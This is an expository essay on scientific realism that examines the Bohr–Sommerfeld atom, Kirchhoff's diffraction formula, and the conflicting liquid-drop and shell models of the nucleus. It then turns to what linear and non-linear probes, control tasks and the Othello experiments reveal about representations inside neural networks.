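Even if the structural explanation were complete, we would know which structure to believe in only because Dirac's theory came later. Stanford has argued that nineteenth-century physicists would have found it unintelligible to accept that light is a wave while denying that it travels through an ether. Vickers expects him to say the same about accepting Sommerfeld's equations without the orbits.

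Vickers gives two answers. First, some physicists of the time, including Peter Debye, were becoming sceptical of orbits, so the idea would not have seemed absurd to everyone. Second, he is describing what people ought to have believed on the evidence, not what they did believe. On his view, Sommerfeld's success should have raised physicists' confidence in both the structure and the orbits, but much more in the structure, because the predictions depended on it more directly. He does not claim that anyone in 1916 could have cleanly separated the two.

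This is a more modest claim than selective realists usually make, and it relies less on hindsight. But Vickers also says that we have since learned from quantum mechanics not to expect familiar pictures to apply to very small things, and physicists in 1916 had not learned this. They would have seen that the equations in Sommerfeld's derivation described the motion of an electron, and would have had little reason to raise one degree of belief much further than the other. Stanford also objects that if orbits turn out not to have been essential to a derivation that is full of them, antirealists can say the same of whatever looks essential in current theories, leaving realists with much less to believe than they wanted. Vickers had already discussed this objection in 2012.

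### Whether a fertile model must be partly true

The philosopher Ernan McMullin hoped to support realism with another feature of the Bohr–Sommerfeld model, its fertility. The model began with obvious simplifications, and physicists dealt with one anomaly after another by removing them. They gave the nucleus a finite mass, replaced circular orbits with elliptical ones, added relativity, and finally gave the electron spin. McMullin argued that this would work only if the original model was a simplified description of the atom's real structure. His argument doesn't require novel predictions, so it would help a realist who doubted that Sommerfeld's predictions were novel.

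Schindler replies that the history does not fit McMullin's account. Sommerfeld kept circular orbits alongside elliptical ones, and even assumed that circular orbits were the most likely in order to account for the brightness of the lines. McMullin said that ellipses are the normal paths for bodies under an inverse-square force, but this appeals to classical mechanics to support a model whose electrons already broke classical laws. George Uhlenbeck and Samuel Goudsmit introduced spin in 1925 to account for the way some spectral lines split in a magnetic field, and McMullin himself admitted that nothing in the original model suggested it. Schindler's criticisms of the helium episode are less convincing. He is right that doubling the nuclear charge does not remove a simplification, but correcting for the finite mass of the nucleus plainly does.

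He agrees with McMullin that the changes were not arbitrary, and contrasts them with a case from the theory of gases. In that theory, the ratio of a gas's specific heat at constant pressure to its specific heat at constant volume is (2 + f)/f, where f is the number of independent ways a molecule can move. For a molecule of two atoms, with three directions of travel, two of rotation and one for vibration, the ratio is 8/6, or 1.33. Experimenters had measured about 1.4. In 1876 Ludwig Boltzmann got this value by leaving out the vibration, which makes f equal to 5. James Clerk Maxwell and others objected that molecules must vibrate, and the problem stayed open until quantum mechanics explained why the vibration hardly contributes at room temperature.

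Schindler uses the case to show that not every theory can absorb an anomaly in a way that physicists find plausible. It also shows that their sense of plausibility was unreliable, since they welcomed Sommerfeld's ellipses, which do not exist, and resisted Boltzmann's omission, which was correct. Schindler concludes that the fertility of the Bohr–Sommerfeld model does not support realism, because the model's well-defined orbits were radically false. He does not think this favors empiricism either, since empiricists have no reason to care whether a theory fits the facts in a natural or a contrived way.

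### Kirchhoff's theory of diffraction

It is still unclear how much of Sommerfeld's success was coincidence. Physicists understand much better why Gustav Kirchhoff succeeded in 1882 with his formula for the pattern that light makes after passing through a hole in a screen. Saatsi and Vickers (2011), in *Miraculous Success?*, introduced his theory to the realism debate because its assumptions contradict each other and some are badly false, yet the formula is extremely accurate. It works as long as the hole is several wavelengths wide and both the source and the observer are several wavelengths away from it.

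Kirchhoff began with a theorem that gives the amplitude U of a wave at a point P from its values on any closed surface around P:

U(P) = (1/4π) ∫ [U ∂/∂n(e^(iks)/s) − (e^(iks)/s) ∂U/∂n] dS.

Here s is the distance from P to a point on the surface, k is now 2π divided by the wavelength, and ∂/∂n is the rate of change as one moves inwards from the surface. He chose a surface made up of the hole, the dark side of the screen and a very large sphere. He then made three assumptions:

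1. In the hole, the light is just as it would be without the screen.
2. Immediately behind the solid part of the screen, both U and ∂U/∂n are zero.
3. The distant sphere contributes nothing.

Only the hole then matters, and adding up the contributions from every part of it gives the formula.

But U and ∂U/∂n are not independent. Fixing either one over the whole surface is enough to determine the wave, and if both are zero on any finite part of the screen, the wave must be zero everywhere. Poincaré also pointed out in 1892 that the light calculated from Kirchhoff's formula at the screen itself contradicts the values Kirchhoff assumed there.

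Fixing only U behind the screen, or only ∂U/∂n, removes the contradiction. The two choices give two consistent theories, named after Lord Rayleigh and Sommerfeld, and Kirchhoff's formula is exactly the average of their predictions. But a realist cannot simply call one of them the true part of Kirchhoff's theory, because Kirchhoff's derivation needs both conditions and his formula is in many circumstances more accurate than either.

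The falsity of Kirchhoff's assumptions is a greater problem for realists than the contradiction between them. When physicists apply Maxwell's equations to a long slit in a thin, perfectly conducting screen, the screen considerably disturbs the light in the opening. For light polarised along the slit, the amplitude rises and falls across the opening, whereas Kirchhoff assumed it was uniform. Yet the pattern they calculate far from the slit is almost identical to his.

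Kirchhoff's error was large but hardly affected his result, and Geoffrey Brooker explained why in a textbook on optics. The difference between the real amplitude and Kirchhoff's is close to a sine wave whose period is one wavelength of the light. As in a diffraction grating, a pattern that repeats every distance d across an opening sends light out at an angle θ, where sin θ is the wavelength divided by d. If d equals the wavelength, sin θ is 1 and θ is 90 degrees, so the light travels along the screen and almost none of it reaches the observer.

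Saatsi and Vickers use Kirchhoff's case against what they call naive optimism, the view that every significant novel success is explained by the truth of the assumptions essential to deriving it. Kirchhoff's assumptions about the hole and the screen were essential and had a sensible physical motivation, so a naive optimist would have wrongly believed them. The assumptions are mistaken about the size of the waves, and that error does not depend on whether the waves travel in an ether.

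A selective realist might try to weaken Kirchhoff's assumptions, as Saatsi does with other inconsistent models. The amplitude Kirchhoff assumed and the actual amplitude agree in the part that varies slowly across the opening, and only that part has much effect on the distant pattern. This may be the right explanation of his success, but nobody could have given it in 1882. Saatsi and Vickers find no natural correspondence between Kirchhoff's theory and Maxwell's that would let even a structural realist count the case as support.

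Saatsi and Vickers do not conclude that success is generally a poor guide to truth. Physicists studied how waves behave and found that Kirchhoff's error was harmless because many different amplitudes in the opening lead to nearly the same diffraction pattern. This explanation is specific to diffraction. It gives no reason to think that theories of atoms or genes could contain errors this large and still fit the evidence from Brownian motion or inheritance. The realist can therefore treat diffraction as a special case, but Saatsi and Vickers admit that they cannot yet say in general terms what makes it special. Until someone can, a realist has no general way to tell whether a new and successful theory belongs to a field where large errors go unnoticed.

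Kirchhoff's formula also does not determine what the light does in the hole. In 1966 E. W. Marchand and Emil Wolf derived the same formula from consistent assumptions, by adding waves that scatter from the edges of the hole. Their account of the light in the hole is quite different from Kirchhoff's and much closer to what Maxwell's equations imply. Both accounts predict the same distant pattern, so measurements of that pattern could not have favoured one over the other.

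## Successful models of one object that contradict each other

Kirchhoff's account of the light in the hole contradicts Marchand and Wolf's, but physicists can use Maxwell's equations to find out which is closer to the truth. For much of the twentieth century they had no comparable check on their models of the atomic nucleus. They treated it as a drop of liquid to explain fission, and as a set of almost independent particles to explain its energy levels. The two models seem inconsistent, because they disagree about what happens inside the same nucleus. A similar problem arises with rival dictionaries of features for one neural network.

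A nucleus consists of protons and neutrons, which physicists together call nucleons. Lead-208, for example, has 82 protons and 126 neutrons. The textbook chapter *Nuclear Models* explains that physicists developed several models because nobody knew how to solve Schrödinger's equation for so many interacting particles. Each model rests on different simplifying assumptions and explains only some of the data.

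### The liquid drop

The liquid-drop model treats nucleons like molecules in a drop of water, each attracting only its near neighbours and constantly colliding with them. Bohr used this picture in 1936 to explain why nuclei capture slow neutrons more often than they scatter them. On Bohr's account, as Penn (2021) describes it in *What's Really Going On*, the incoming neutron strikes a nucleon, which strikes others, and the neutron's energy soon spreads through the whole nucleus. A nucleon can then escape only if enough energy happens to collect on it. In 1939 Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained fission as the splitting of such a drop.

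The model also leads to a formula for a nucleus's binding energy, the energy needed to separate all its nucleons. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker published a version in 1935. For Z protons, N neutrons and A nucleons in total, it is

B = a_V A − a_S A^(2/3) − a_C Z²/A^(1/3) − a_A (N − Z)²/A + δ.

The table applies the formula to lead-208, using a common textbook set of coefficients that physicists fitted to measured nuclei. Energies are in millions of electronvolts (MeV).

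| Term | Reason for it | Coefficient | Lead-208 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Each nucleon attracts its neighbours, so binding grows with A | a_V = 15.75 | +3,276.0 |
| Surface | Nucleons at the surface have fewer neighbours | a_S = 17.8 | −624.9 |
| Electrical | Protons repel one another | a_C = 0.711 | −806.9 |
| Asymmetry | Unequal numbers of protons and neutrons weaken the binding | a_A = 23.7 | −220.6 |
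| Pairing | Like nucleons bind in pairs; δ = 11.18/√A if Z and N are both even | 11.18 | +0.8 |
| Total | | | 1,624.4 |

The measured value is 1,636.4 MeV, so the formula is wrong by less than one per cent. The formula also explains why fission releases energy. If uranium-238 splits into equal halves, the surface energy rises by 178 MeV, because two small drops have more surface than one large drop. But the electrical energy falls by 359 MeV, because the protons are in two separate groups. The split therefore releases about 180 MeV, close to what experimenters find.

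The 12 MeV shortfall for lead-208 is small but systematic. Its size depends on a convention, since some textbooks use Z(Z − 1) instead of Z² because a proton does not repel itself. With the same coefficients, this raises the result for lead-208 to 1,634 MeV, which almost removes the shortfall. But it also raises the result for uranium-238 from 1,804 to 1,815 MeV, further above the measured 1,802. With either version, the formula underestimates lead-208 by about 15 MeV relative to uranium-238.

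The energy needed to remove a single neutron shows the problem more directly. It is 7.4 MeV for lead-208 but only 3.9 MeV for lead-209, which has 127 neutrons. The formula gives 6.9 and 5.2 MeV, a much smaller drop.

### The shell model

Nuclei with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 or 126 protons or neutrons are unusually stable. Physicists call these the magic numbers, and lead-208 has a magic number of both protons and neutrons. The drop formula cannot produce them because, apart from the pairing term, it changes smoothly as one adds nucleons.

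In the shell model, each nucleon moves almost independently in a common field, which represents the average attraction of all the others. The field allows only certain states, as in an atom. According to the Pauli exclusion principle, two identical nucleons cannot occupy the same state, so they fill the available states from the lowest energy upwards. The magic numbers then follow from counting:

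1. Suppose that the field pulls each nucleon towards the centre with a force proportional to its distance from there. The energy levels are then evenly spaced and hold 2, 6, 12, 20, 30 and 42 neutrons, and as many protons.
2. These levels are full at totals of 2, 8, 20, 40, 70 and 112. Only the first three totals are magic.
3. In 1949 Maria Goeppert Mayer and Hans Jensen independently proposed a strong coupling between a nucleon's spin and its orbital motion. It lowers the energy of states in which the two point the same way, especially those with the most angular momentum.
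4. In the fourth level, eight states move down far enough to form a shell of their own, which gives 20 + 8 = 28. From the next three levels, groups of 10, 12 and 14 states join the shell below. This gives 40 + 10 = 50, 70 + 12 = 82 and 112 + 14 = 126.

The gaps between shells explain the drop formula's error. The formula follows the average trend, as if the levels were spread evenly. When a shell has just filled, its nucleons have less energy than they would with evenly spread levels, so the nucleus is more tightly bound than the formula predicts. The next neutron has to go above the gap, so it is easy to remove.

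Mayer and Jensen already knew the magic numbers and chose the coupling to reproduce them, so reproducing them was not a novel prediction. But the order of the states also determines the angular momentum that the model gives for bismuth-209, which has one more proton than lead-208. In the model, the full shells contribute no angular momentum and the extra proton contributes 9/2 units, which is the measured value for the whole nucleus.

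### Which claims conflict

Penn lists several conflicts between the models, but some of them are doubtful. He takes the shell model to imply that a nucleus's radius depends on how its shells fill, whereas in the drop model it depends on the cube root of A. But physicists using the shell model usually choose a field whose width grows with the cube root of A, so the models largely agree about size. Penn also contrasts the shell model's rich internal structure with the drop model's lack of any, but physicists can leave the shells out of a model without denying that they exist.

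The two models conflict most clearly over how nucleons move. In the drop model, a nucleon travels only a small fraction of the nucleus's width before it collides and shares its energy. In the shell model, it can cross the nucleus repeatedly without colliding, so it keeps its own energy and angular momentum. The two descriptions cannot both be true of one nucleus in the same state.

However, much of the drop model's success does not depend on collisions. The volume and surface terms require only that nucleons attract their near neighbours and pack together at a constant density, as they would in a solid. The asymmetry term has no counterpart in a drop of water, and about half of it follows from the Pauli principle, because extra neutrons must occupy higher-energy states. The binding-energy formula is therefore weak evidence that nucleons behave like molecules in a liquid. Bohr's explanation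 of neutron capture relies on collisions much more directly.

### What a perspective tells us

Realists often say that each model is approximately true of some part or aspect of its target. Massimi (2018), in *Perspectival modeling*, explains that this may not be enough, because if two models of the nucleus correctly describe essential properties that are incompatible, the contradiction remains even though each description is partial.

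Ronald Giere's perspectivism, from 2006, offers the realist another reply. Giere held that scientific claims are true only relative to a perspective, and that a perspective is partly made up of models. A physicist could then say that nucleons collide constantly relative to the drop model's perspective and hardly ever relative to the shell model's. The two claims do not contradict each other because each is made relative to a different perspective.

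In 2011, Morrison used the nuclear models to argue against perspectivism. Massimi reports that Morrison thought it did not help with incompatible models and amounted to a sophisticated instrumentalism. Naming a model in which nucleons in lead-208 collide does not answer the question of whether they do. An instrumentalist could also list which model physicists use for which purpose. Morrison's criticism works against anyone who offers only such a list, but it would be much weaker if a wider theory explained why the nucleus looks like a drop in some experiments and like a set of shells in others.

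In 2005 Alexander Rueger suggested that contradictory models describe how a system appears from different perspectives, although they seem to describe what it is like in itself, and that these appearances are compatible. Chakravartty (2010), in *Perspectivism, inconsistent models, and contrastive explanation*, gives the example of a friend who looks tall across a lunch table and small in the distance. The friend's height and the laws of optics together explain both appearances. But Rueger's proposal does not identify what in the nucleus corresponds to the friend's height. Chakravartty thinks the proposal is a step in the right direction but somewhat vague as a general formula.

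Chakravartty tries to make this more precise by interpreting models as descriptions of dispositions, which are tendencies to behave in certain ways under certain conditions. Salt dissolves in fresh water but not in water already saturated with salt. These facts are consistent, because "it dissolves in these conditions and not in those" is true from every perspective. Chakravartty discusses salt, fluids and light, but the idea extends to nuclei. A uranium nucleus is disposed to split when it absorbs a neutron. It is also disposed to absorb radiation of certain energies, which raises it to a higher energy state.

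This removes the contradiction between descriptions of how a nucleus responds to different experiments. But the two models also differ about an undisturbed lead nucleus in its lowest state, and a list of its responses does not settle what its nucleons are doing. Chakravartty accepts that we may know a disposition without knowing what underlies it. He also lets readers who distrust dispositions replace them with conditional statements about what happens in given circumstances. An instrumentalist could accept many such statements as summaries of experiments, so it is unclear how much realism about the inside of the nucleus this account supports.

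### Exploring what is possible

Massimi instead questions how the contradiction arises. She traces it to two hidden premises, both of which she rejects. The first is that a model represents its target by matching it one to one, feature by feature. The second is that certain essential properties of the target make the model's claims true. A child's construction-kit model of the Forth Bridge, for example, matches the bridge in many respects but is not a scientific model, so matching is not enough to explain how scientific models represent.

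Massimi thinks scientists use some models to explore what might exist. Her 2018 examples come from particle physics, where researchers use models of possible new particles to guide searches at the Large Hadron Collider. Such models can contradict each other harmlessly because nobody claims that all the particles exist. Researchers learn something even if they rule out every possibility. In her 2022 book, *Perspectival Realism*, Massimi applies a similar account to the atomic nucleus. She calls models "inferential blueprints", which scientists with different perspectives use to work out what could be the case and to identify phenomena that remain stable across those perspectives.

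This account is plausible for the 1930s, when physicists were still trying out pictures of the nucleus. It fits calculations of the binding energy of lead-208 less well, because that nucleus certainly exists. Also, two claims about how often its nucleons collide contradict each other whether or not anyone thinks the rate is essential to the nucleus. A referee of the 2018 paper raised a similar objection. Massimi answered that the contradiction disappears if we treat the models as fictions, but she admitted that this means relaxing the realist aim.

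The review of Massimi's *Perspectival Realism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews makes a more general objection. Massimi bases her realism on lawlike connections in nature that are the same from every perspective. The review argues that her position is therefore realist only where it is not perspectival, and that someone who rejects realism could accept the perspectival part. Her account may explain why having several models is useful, but the support for realism has to come from the connections that do not depend on any of them.

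Physicists use the drop model for fission and the shell model for energy levels. Instrumentalists don't have to reconcile the two, because they see no reason to believe either. Physicists also combine the models: the version of Weizsäcker's formula that Penn gives ends with shell terms that correct the drop model's energy. An instrumentalist can accept the combined formula as a better tool, but instrumentalism doesn't explain why the drop model's errors appear just where the shell model has gaps. A realist can explain this by saying that nuclei have both a smooth average trend and real gaps between their energy levels.

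Penn makes a different realist proposal, that the models conflict only if we take them to describe things, such as a drop or a set of shells. If we take them to describe processes, he thinks they are compatible, because both include the same attraction between nucleons and the same electrical repulsion between protons, and each leaves out whatever matters little for its purpose. But collisions are processes too, and the models imply different collision rates. Penn himself says the shell model requires collisions to be rare. His proposal can succeed only if the collision rate really changes with the circumstances.

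### Why dense matter can be easy to cross

A simple estimate seems to favour the drop model. Nuclear matter has about 0.16 nucleons per cubic femtometre (a femtometre is 10⁻¹⁵ metres). At the energies typical of a nucleus, two free nucleons scatter off each other with a cross-section (effective target area) of roughly 10 square femtometres. A nucleon should therefore travel only about 1/(0.16 × 10) ≈ 0.6 femtometres between collisions, far less than the diameter of a lead-208 nucleus, which is about 14 femtometres.

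But this estimate ignores the Pauli principle, which prevents most of the collisions:

1. In the shell model's picture of a nucleus in its lowest state, nucleons fill all the states up to some energy E_F.
2. Any two of them have a combined energy of no more than 2E_F.
3. A collision that changed their motion would have to move both into empty states, which lie above E_F, so their combined energy would then be more than 2E_F.
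4. Energy is conserved, so the collision cannot happen.

Suppose a neutron enters the nucleus from outside with an energy 8 MeV above E_F, which is about 37 MeV above the bottom of the field. In a uniform gas of nucleons that scatter equally in all directions, the Pauli principle still blocks about 97 per cent of its collisions. The distance between collisions rises from 0.6 to about 20 femtometres, so the neutron can often cross the nucleus without colliding. This fits the optical model, in which a nucleus is partly transparent to incoming particles, as cloudy glass is to light. Peierls (1959), in *The Atomic Nucleus*, described it alongside the drop and shell models as another picture of the nucleus. A slow neutron can still be captured, because it may cross the nucleus many times before it gets out.

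The rate of collisions therefore does depend on the circumstances, as Penn's argument requires. The shell model is approximately true of a nucleus in its lowest state, and Bohr's picture becomes more accurate as the nucleus gains energy. The two are not equally good perspectives on the same condition. The drop model is false if it is read as claiming that nucleons collide constantly in undisturbed lead-208, but its binding-energy formula still holds because it does not depend on that claim.

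Nucleons that rarely collide can still move together, as they do when a nucleus vibrates or splits. The physics paper *Complementarity in nuclear structure studies* (2015) describes nuclei as showing both collective and single-particle behaviour. Different reactions reveal different aspects of a nucleus, and the results sometimes seem to conflict. In one of the paper's examples, physicists responded to the conflict by reinterpreting the structure of the nucleus instead of simply assigning each result to its own perspective.

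### Starting from the forces

The argument from the Pauli principle assumes that nucleons occupy the states of a common field, so it does not explain why nucleons that attract one another so strongly should move as if in such a field. To explain that, physicists have to calculate the behavior of a whole nucleus from the forces between its nucleons, which they call an *ab initio* ("from the beginning") calculation.

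Such calculations long worked only for light nuclei. They had reached tin before Hu and colleagues extended them to lead-208 (*Ab initio predictions link the neutron skin of 208Pb to nuclear forces*, 2021), using forces between pairs and triples of nucleons that respect the low-energy symmetries of the theory of quarks. The same framework covers scattering between nucleons, the properties of lead-208 and the behaviour of bulk nuclear matter. The 2026 review *Constraining Nuclear Matter from Finite Nuclei* presents this result as the culmination of a rapid advance to heavier nuclei.

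This weakens Morrison's objection, because there is now a wider theory for at least some heavy nuclei. In this theory, a nucleus is a quantum system of interacting nucleons, and the two older models are approximations that leave out different things. Calculations usually begin with a shell-model state and then correct it for how nucleons affect one another, which is easiest when the shells are full, as in lead-208. The corrections are substantial. When experimenters use electrons to knock protons out of nuclei, they find only about two-thirds of the strength expected if the protons moved independently. So the shell model is not literally true either, even for a nucleus in its lowest state.

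Calculations from nuclear forces have not replaced the older models. Physicists still study the fission of uranium with models that describe the nucleus as a whole, because the full calculation is too hard. The calculations also use force constants that physicists fit to data, so they do not derive the properties of lead-208 from the theory of quarks alone.

Testing the results can also involve other nuclear models, because the value that the theory has to match may depend partly on them. Lead-208, for example, has a neutron skin, which means that its neutrons extend slightly further out than its protons. Experimenters scatter electrons off the nucleus and measure a small asymmetry, but *Constraining Nuclear Matter from Finite Nuclei* notes that they need nuclear models to infer the skin's thickness from it. In the main experiments, these models described the nucleus through its densities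 rather than calculating it from the forces.

Physicists can also transform the forces mathematically so that nucleons come very close together less often, and adjust the rest of the calculation to match, without changing any of the predicted energies or scattering results. Two physicists can therefore disagree about how often the nucleons in lead-208 come close together while agreeing about everything they can measure. A realist has good reason to believe in the gap above the 126th neutron, which appears in the measured energies, but not in any one account of how often the nucleons come close together.

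## What probes show about a neural network

Unlike physicists who study a nucleus, researchers who study a neural network can inspect its internal state directly. They often begin with a probe, whose accuracy is easy to measure but can easily be misinterpreted.

### Training a linear probe

Take the earlier example of a probe for whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. Researchers train it as follows:

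1. They collect sentences and give each a label y, which is 1 if the subject is plural and 0 if it is singular.
2. They run every sentence through the network, leaving its weights alone, and record the activation h of one layer at one word. This is a list of d numbers, and in a large model d may be 4,096.
3. The probe has d weights, w, and one further number, b. It calculates the score w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b, and predicts "plural" if the score is positive.
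4. An algorithm adjusts w and b on some of the sentences. It usually turns the score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and raises the probability of the correct labels.
5. The researchers measure the probe's accuracy on the remaining sentences, the held-out data.

The points where w·h + b = 0 form a flat boundary in the space of activations, and the vector w is perpendicular to it. A non-linear probe has an extra layer of neurons between h and the prediction, so its boundary can bend.

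High accuracy on held-out data shows that a probe can read a property off a layer, but not that the network uses that property, as Millière and Buckner warned. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a probe that predicts whether a model will refuse a request. Its success shows that refusal can be decoded from the layer, but not that the layer computes refusal or that the model represents refusal there. The layer may contain some other property that usually accompanies refusal. Low accuracy also proves little, because the probe may just be too simple, as Barez and colleagues point out.

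Even the claim that the activations "contain information" about the property is weaker than it sounds, because the input sentence already contains that information and no layer can contain more of it than the input does. Hewitt and Liang (2019) observe in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a layer loses no information, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. So we learn something about the network from a probe only if it shows that the network has made the property easier to read than it was in the input.

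### Why a perfect fit can mean nothing

If three points on a page are not in a row, a straight line can separate them by label, however two labels are assigned. No straight line can do this for the four corners of a square when opposite corners have the same label and adjacent corners have different ones.

In d dimensions, a linear probe can fit any assignment of two labels to up to d + 1 points in general position (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on). The probe has d + 1 adjustable numbers, the weights and b. It fits n examples if these numbers solve n equations, w·hᵢ + b = 1 for examples with one label and w·hᵢ + b = −1 for the others. If n is at most d + 1 and the points are in general position, the equations are independent and always have a solution. A probe can therefore fit 1,000 such examples in 4,096 dimensions perfectly, even if the labels are random.

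Held-out data reveal this failure, because a probe fitted to coin tosses will be right about half the time on new examples. But they do not help if the probe has learned a shortcut that also works on the new examples. For example, in a test of whether activations contain parts of speech, the held-out sentences mostly reuse words from the training sentences. A probe could identify each word and assign its usual tag, whatever the network had computed about grammar.

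Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how much a probe can do in this way. They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018, on newspaper text with 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used the same tag wherever the word appeared. The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

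| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Non-linear, 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Non-linear, 10 hidden neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real parts of speech. The large non-linear probe does nearly as well on random tags, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy on real ones is poor evidence that ELMo encodes grammar. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe is slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, at 96.6 per cent, but its selectivity is higher on the second, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead in accuracy may arise because word identity is easier to read from that layer.

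In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Tiago Pimentel and colleagues agree that probes need controls but object to this one. In English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, whereas in the control task it always has the same tag. The control task is therefore best solved by pure memorisation, which makes it unlike the task it is supposed to check. Their objection is a reason to design each control around the shortcut the probe might be using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such a control. Its probes predict whether transplanting an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe might only be detecting how early a state comes. For the control, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same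 position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their controls.

A probe's accuracy can also be compared with two simpler baselines, a constant guess and a probe on an untrained network. If 90 per cent of the examples have the same label, a probe that always predicts that label is 90 per cent accurate. A network with random weights still preserves some information about its input, so only the accuracy a probe gains on the trained network over the untrained one can be due to training.

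Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, combines such checks by setting a floor and a ceiling for each score. The floor is how well one can predict the property from some simple part of the input, and the ceiling is how well one can predict it from the whole input. Garg trained small networks to estimate an effect from several studies that differ both in their measurement errors and in the effects they were measuring. To weight the studies correctly, a network has to infer how much the underlying effects vary. A probe for the total weight accounted for 64 per cent of its variation on ordinary data, but only 40 per cent on data where measurement error mattered more. It might seem that the network represented the weights less well on the new data. But the ceiling had fallen too, from 82 to 47 per cent, while the floor (the prediction from the measurement errors alone) had risen from 1 to 9. The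 share of the available range that the probe recovered was

(64 − 1)/(82 − 1) ≈ 0.78 before, and (40 − 9)/(47 − 9) ≈ 0.82 after.

The score fell because the new data revealed less about the weights.

### A network trained on lists of moves

The best-known probing experiment concerns the board game Othello. Two players, Black and White, place discs on a board of 64 squares, four of which are filled at the start. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so reconstructing the board from a list of moves takes some work.

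Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network of the same design as a language model to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. Its input was a list of squares such as "C5, D6", with no rules and no description of the board. One version was trained on about 110,000 games by expert players, and its top prediction was an illegal move about 5 per cent of the time. Another was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, which reduced its rate of illegal top predictions from 93 per cent to 0.01 per cent.

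The network had not simply memorised games. Black has four possible opening moves, and Li and colleagues trained another copy on a set of games that left out one of these openings. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table gives the percentage of squares that each probe misclassified at its best layer. A probe that classified every square as empty would be wrong about 47 per cent of the time.

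| Probe | Untrained network | Expert games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7 | 23.6 | 20.4 |
| Non-linear | 25.4 | 9.4 | 1.7 |

The linear probe on the expert-trained network did no better than a probe that identified every filled square and guessed their colours at random. Such a probe would be wrong on half of the filled squares, or about 23.5 per cent of all squares. Identifying the filled squares is easy, since a square is filled once someone has played there. The non-linear probe did far better than the linear one on both trained networks but hardly any better on the untrained one, so most of its success must be due to what the networks had learned. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, and that the representation appears to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

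To test whether the network uses this representation, the researchers picked one disc in a partly played game and adjusted the activations in the later layers until the probe's output showed the disc in the other colour. They then compared the N legal moves on the changed board with the network's top N predictions, counting as errors both the legal moves missed and the illegal ones included. The average number of errors was 2.68 without the adjustment and 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game could reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have learned the right answers for those boards from past games, so this is good evidence that its predictions depend on something like a board.

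### Mine and yours

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the concern that a non-linear probe may have computed the board itself when the network did not. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed this concern by changing the labels. Using the network that Li and colleagues had trained on random games, they labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of by colour. A linear probe for mine, yours or empty classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly at its best layer. In the same tests, a linear probe for black, white or empty never got above 75 per cent, and a non-linear one reached 98.7 per cent.

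The square with matching opposite corners explains the difference. Let one side of the square stand for mine or yours, and the other for whose turn it is:

- If it is Black's turn, a disc that is mine is black and a disc that is yours is white.
- If it is White's turn, a disc that is mine is white and a disc that is yours is black.

Black discs are therefore at two opposite corners and white discs at the other two. If the activations record both variables linearly, a linear probe can read off either one, but only a non-linear probe can combine them to get the colour. The doubt about the non-linear probe was therefore partly right, because the probe did the last step of the computation. The network had done nearly all of the computation by tracking whose disc was whose.

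Nanda and colleagues also found a simpler intervention. When they added the probe's "mine" direction to the activations, the model predicted moves as if an opponent's disc belonged to the current player. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly below the 0.12 they reported for the older method. Adding the "empty" direction made the model predict moves as if a disc had been removed, with an average of 0.02 errors.

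Both probes succeeded, and both could guide successful interventions. They also give the same information about the board, since anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate "mine" into "black" or "white". But they imply different accounts of how the network stores that information, and the original conclusion depended on the researchers' choice of variable. Improving the black-and-white probe could not have revealed this, because it was already very accurate. Nanda and colleagues describe the case as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions". Black and white are the natural categories for someone looking at a board, but the network had to find legal moves for each player in turn, and the rule is the same for both players when stated in terms of mine and yours.

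They go on to suggest that what counts as a natural variable may depend on the observer. A network that calculates gravity, for example, might have a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two bodies. We could call this a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of distance squared, and no probe could show which was right. In the Othello network, however, some of the components that copy information from earlier moves take it only from the current player's moves, and others only from the opponent's. This is evidence, independent of the probes, that "mine and yours" is more than a convenient way for us to label the activations. Linear form also matters for the network's own computation, because each neuron starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, as a linear probe does.

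The result has held up in other networks. *MetaOthello* (2026) describes networks trained on several variants of the rules at once. Linear probes for mine, yours and empty worked for every variant, though somewhat less well than in networks trained on a single game.

### Disputes over the world model

Many researchers take these experiments to show that the network has a world model, an internal model of the process that produces its data. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the case compelling. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the network first updates its board and then uses the board to find legal moves.

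Nanda and colleagues had already found that this account is incomplete. From about the thirtieth move onwards, the network's predicted moves were often all legal at an earlier layer than the one where the probes first got all 64 squares right. Most of the empty squares are legal moves late in a game, so the network may have a quicker method that does not need the whole board. But it still uses the board. When the researchers changed a disc in the second half of a game, the predictions still followed the change, with 0.11 errors on average instead of 1.99. They suggested that the network has several mechanisms for the same task.

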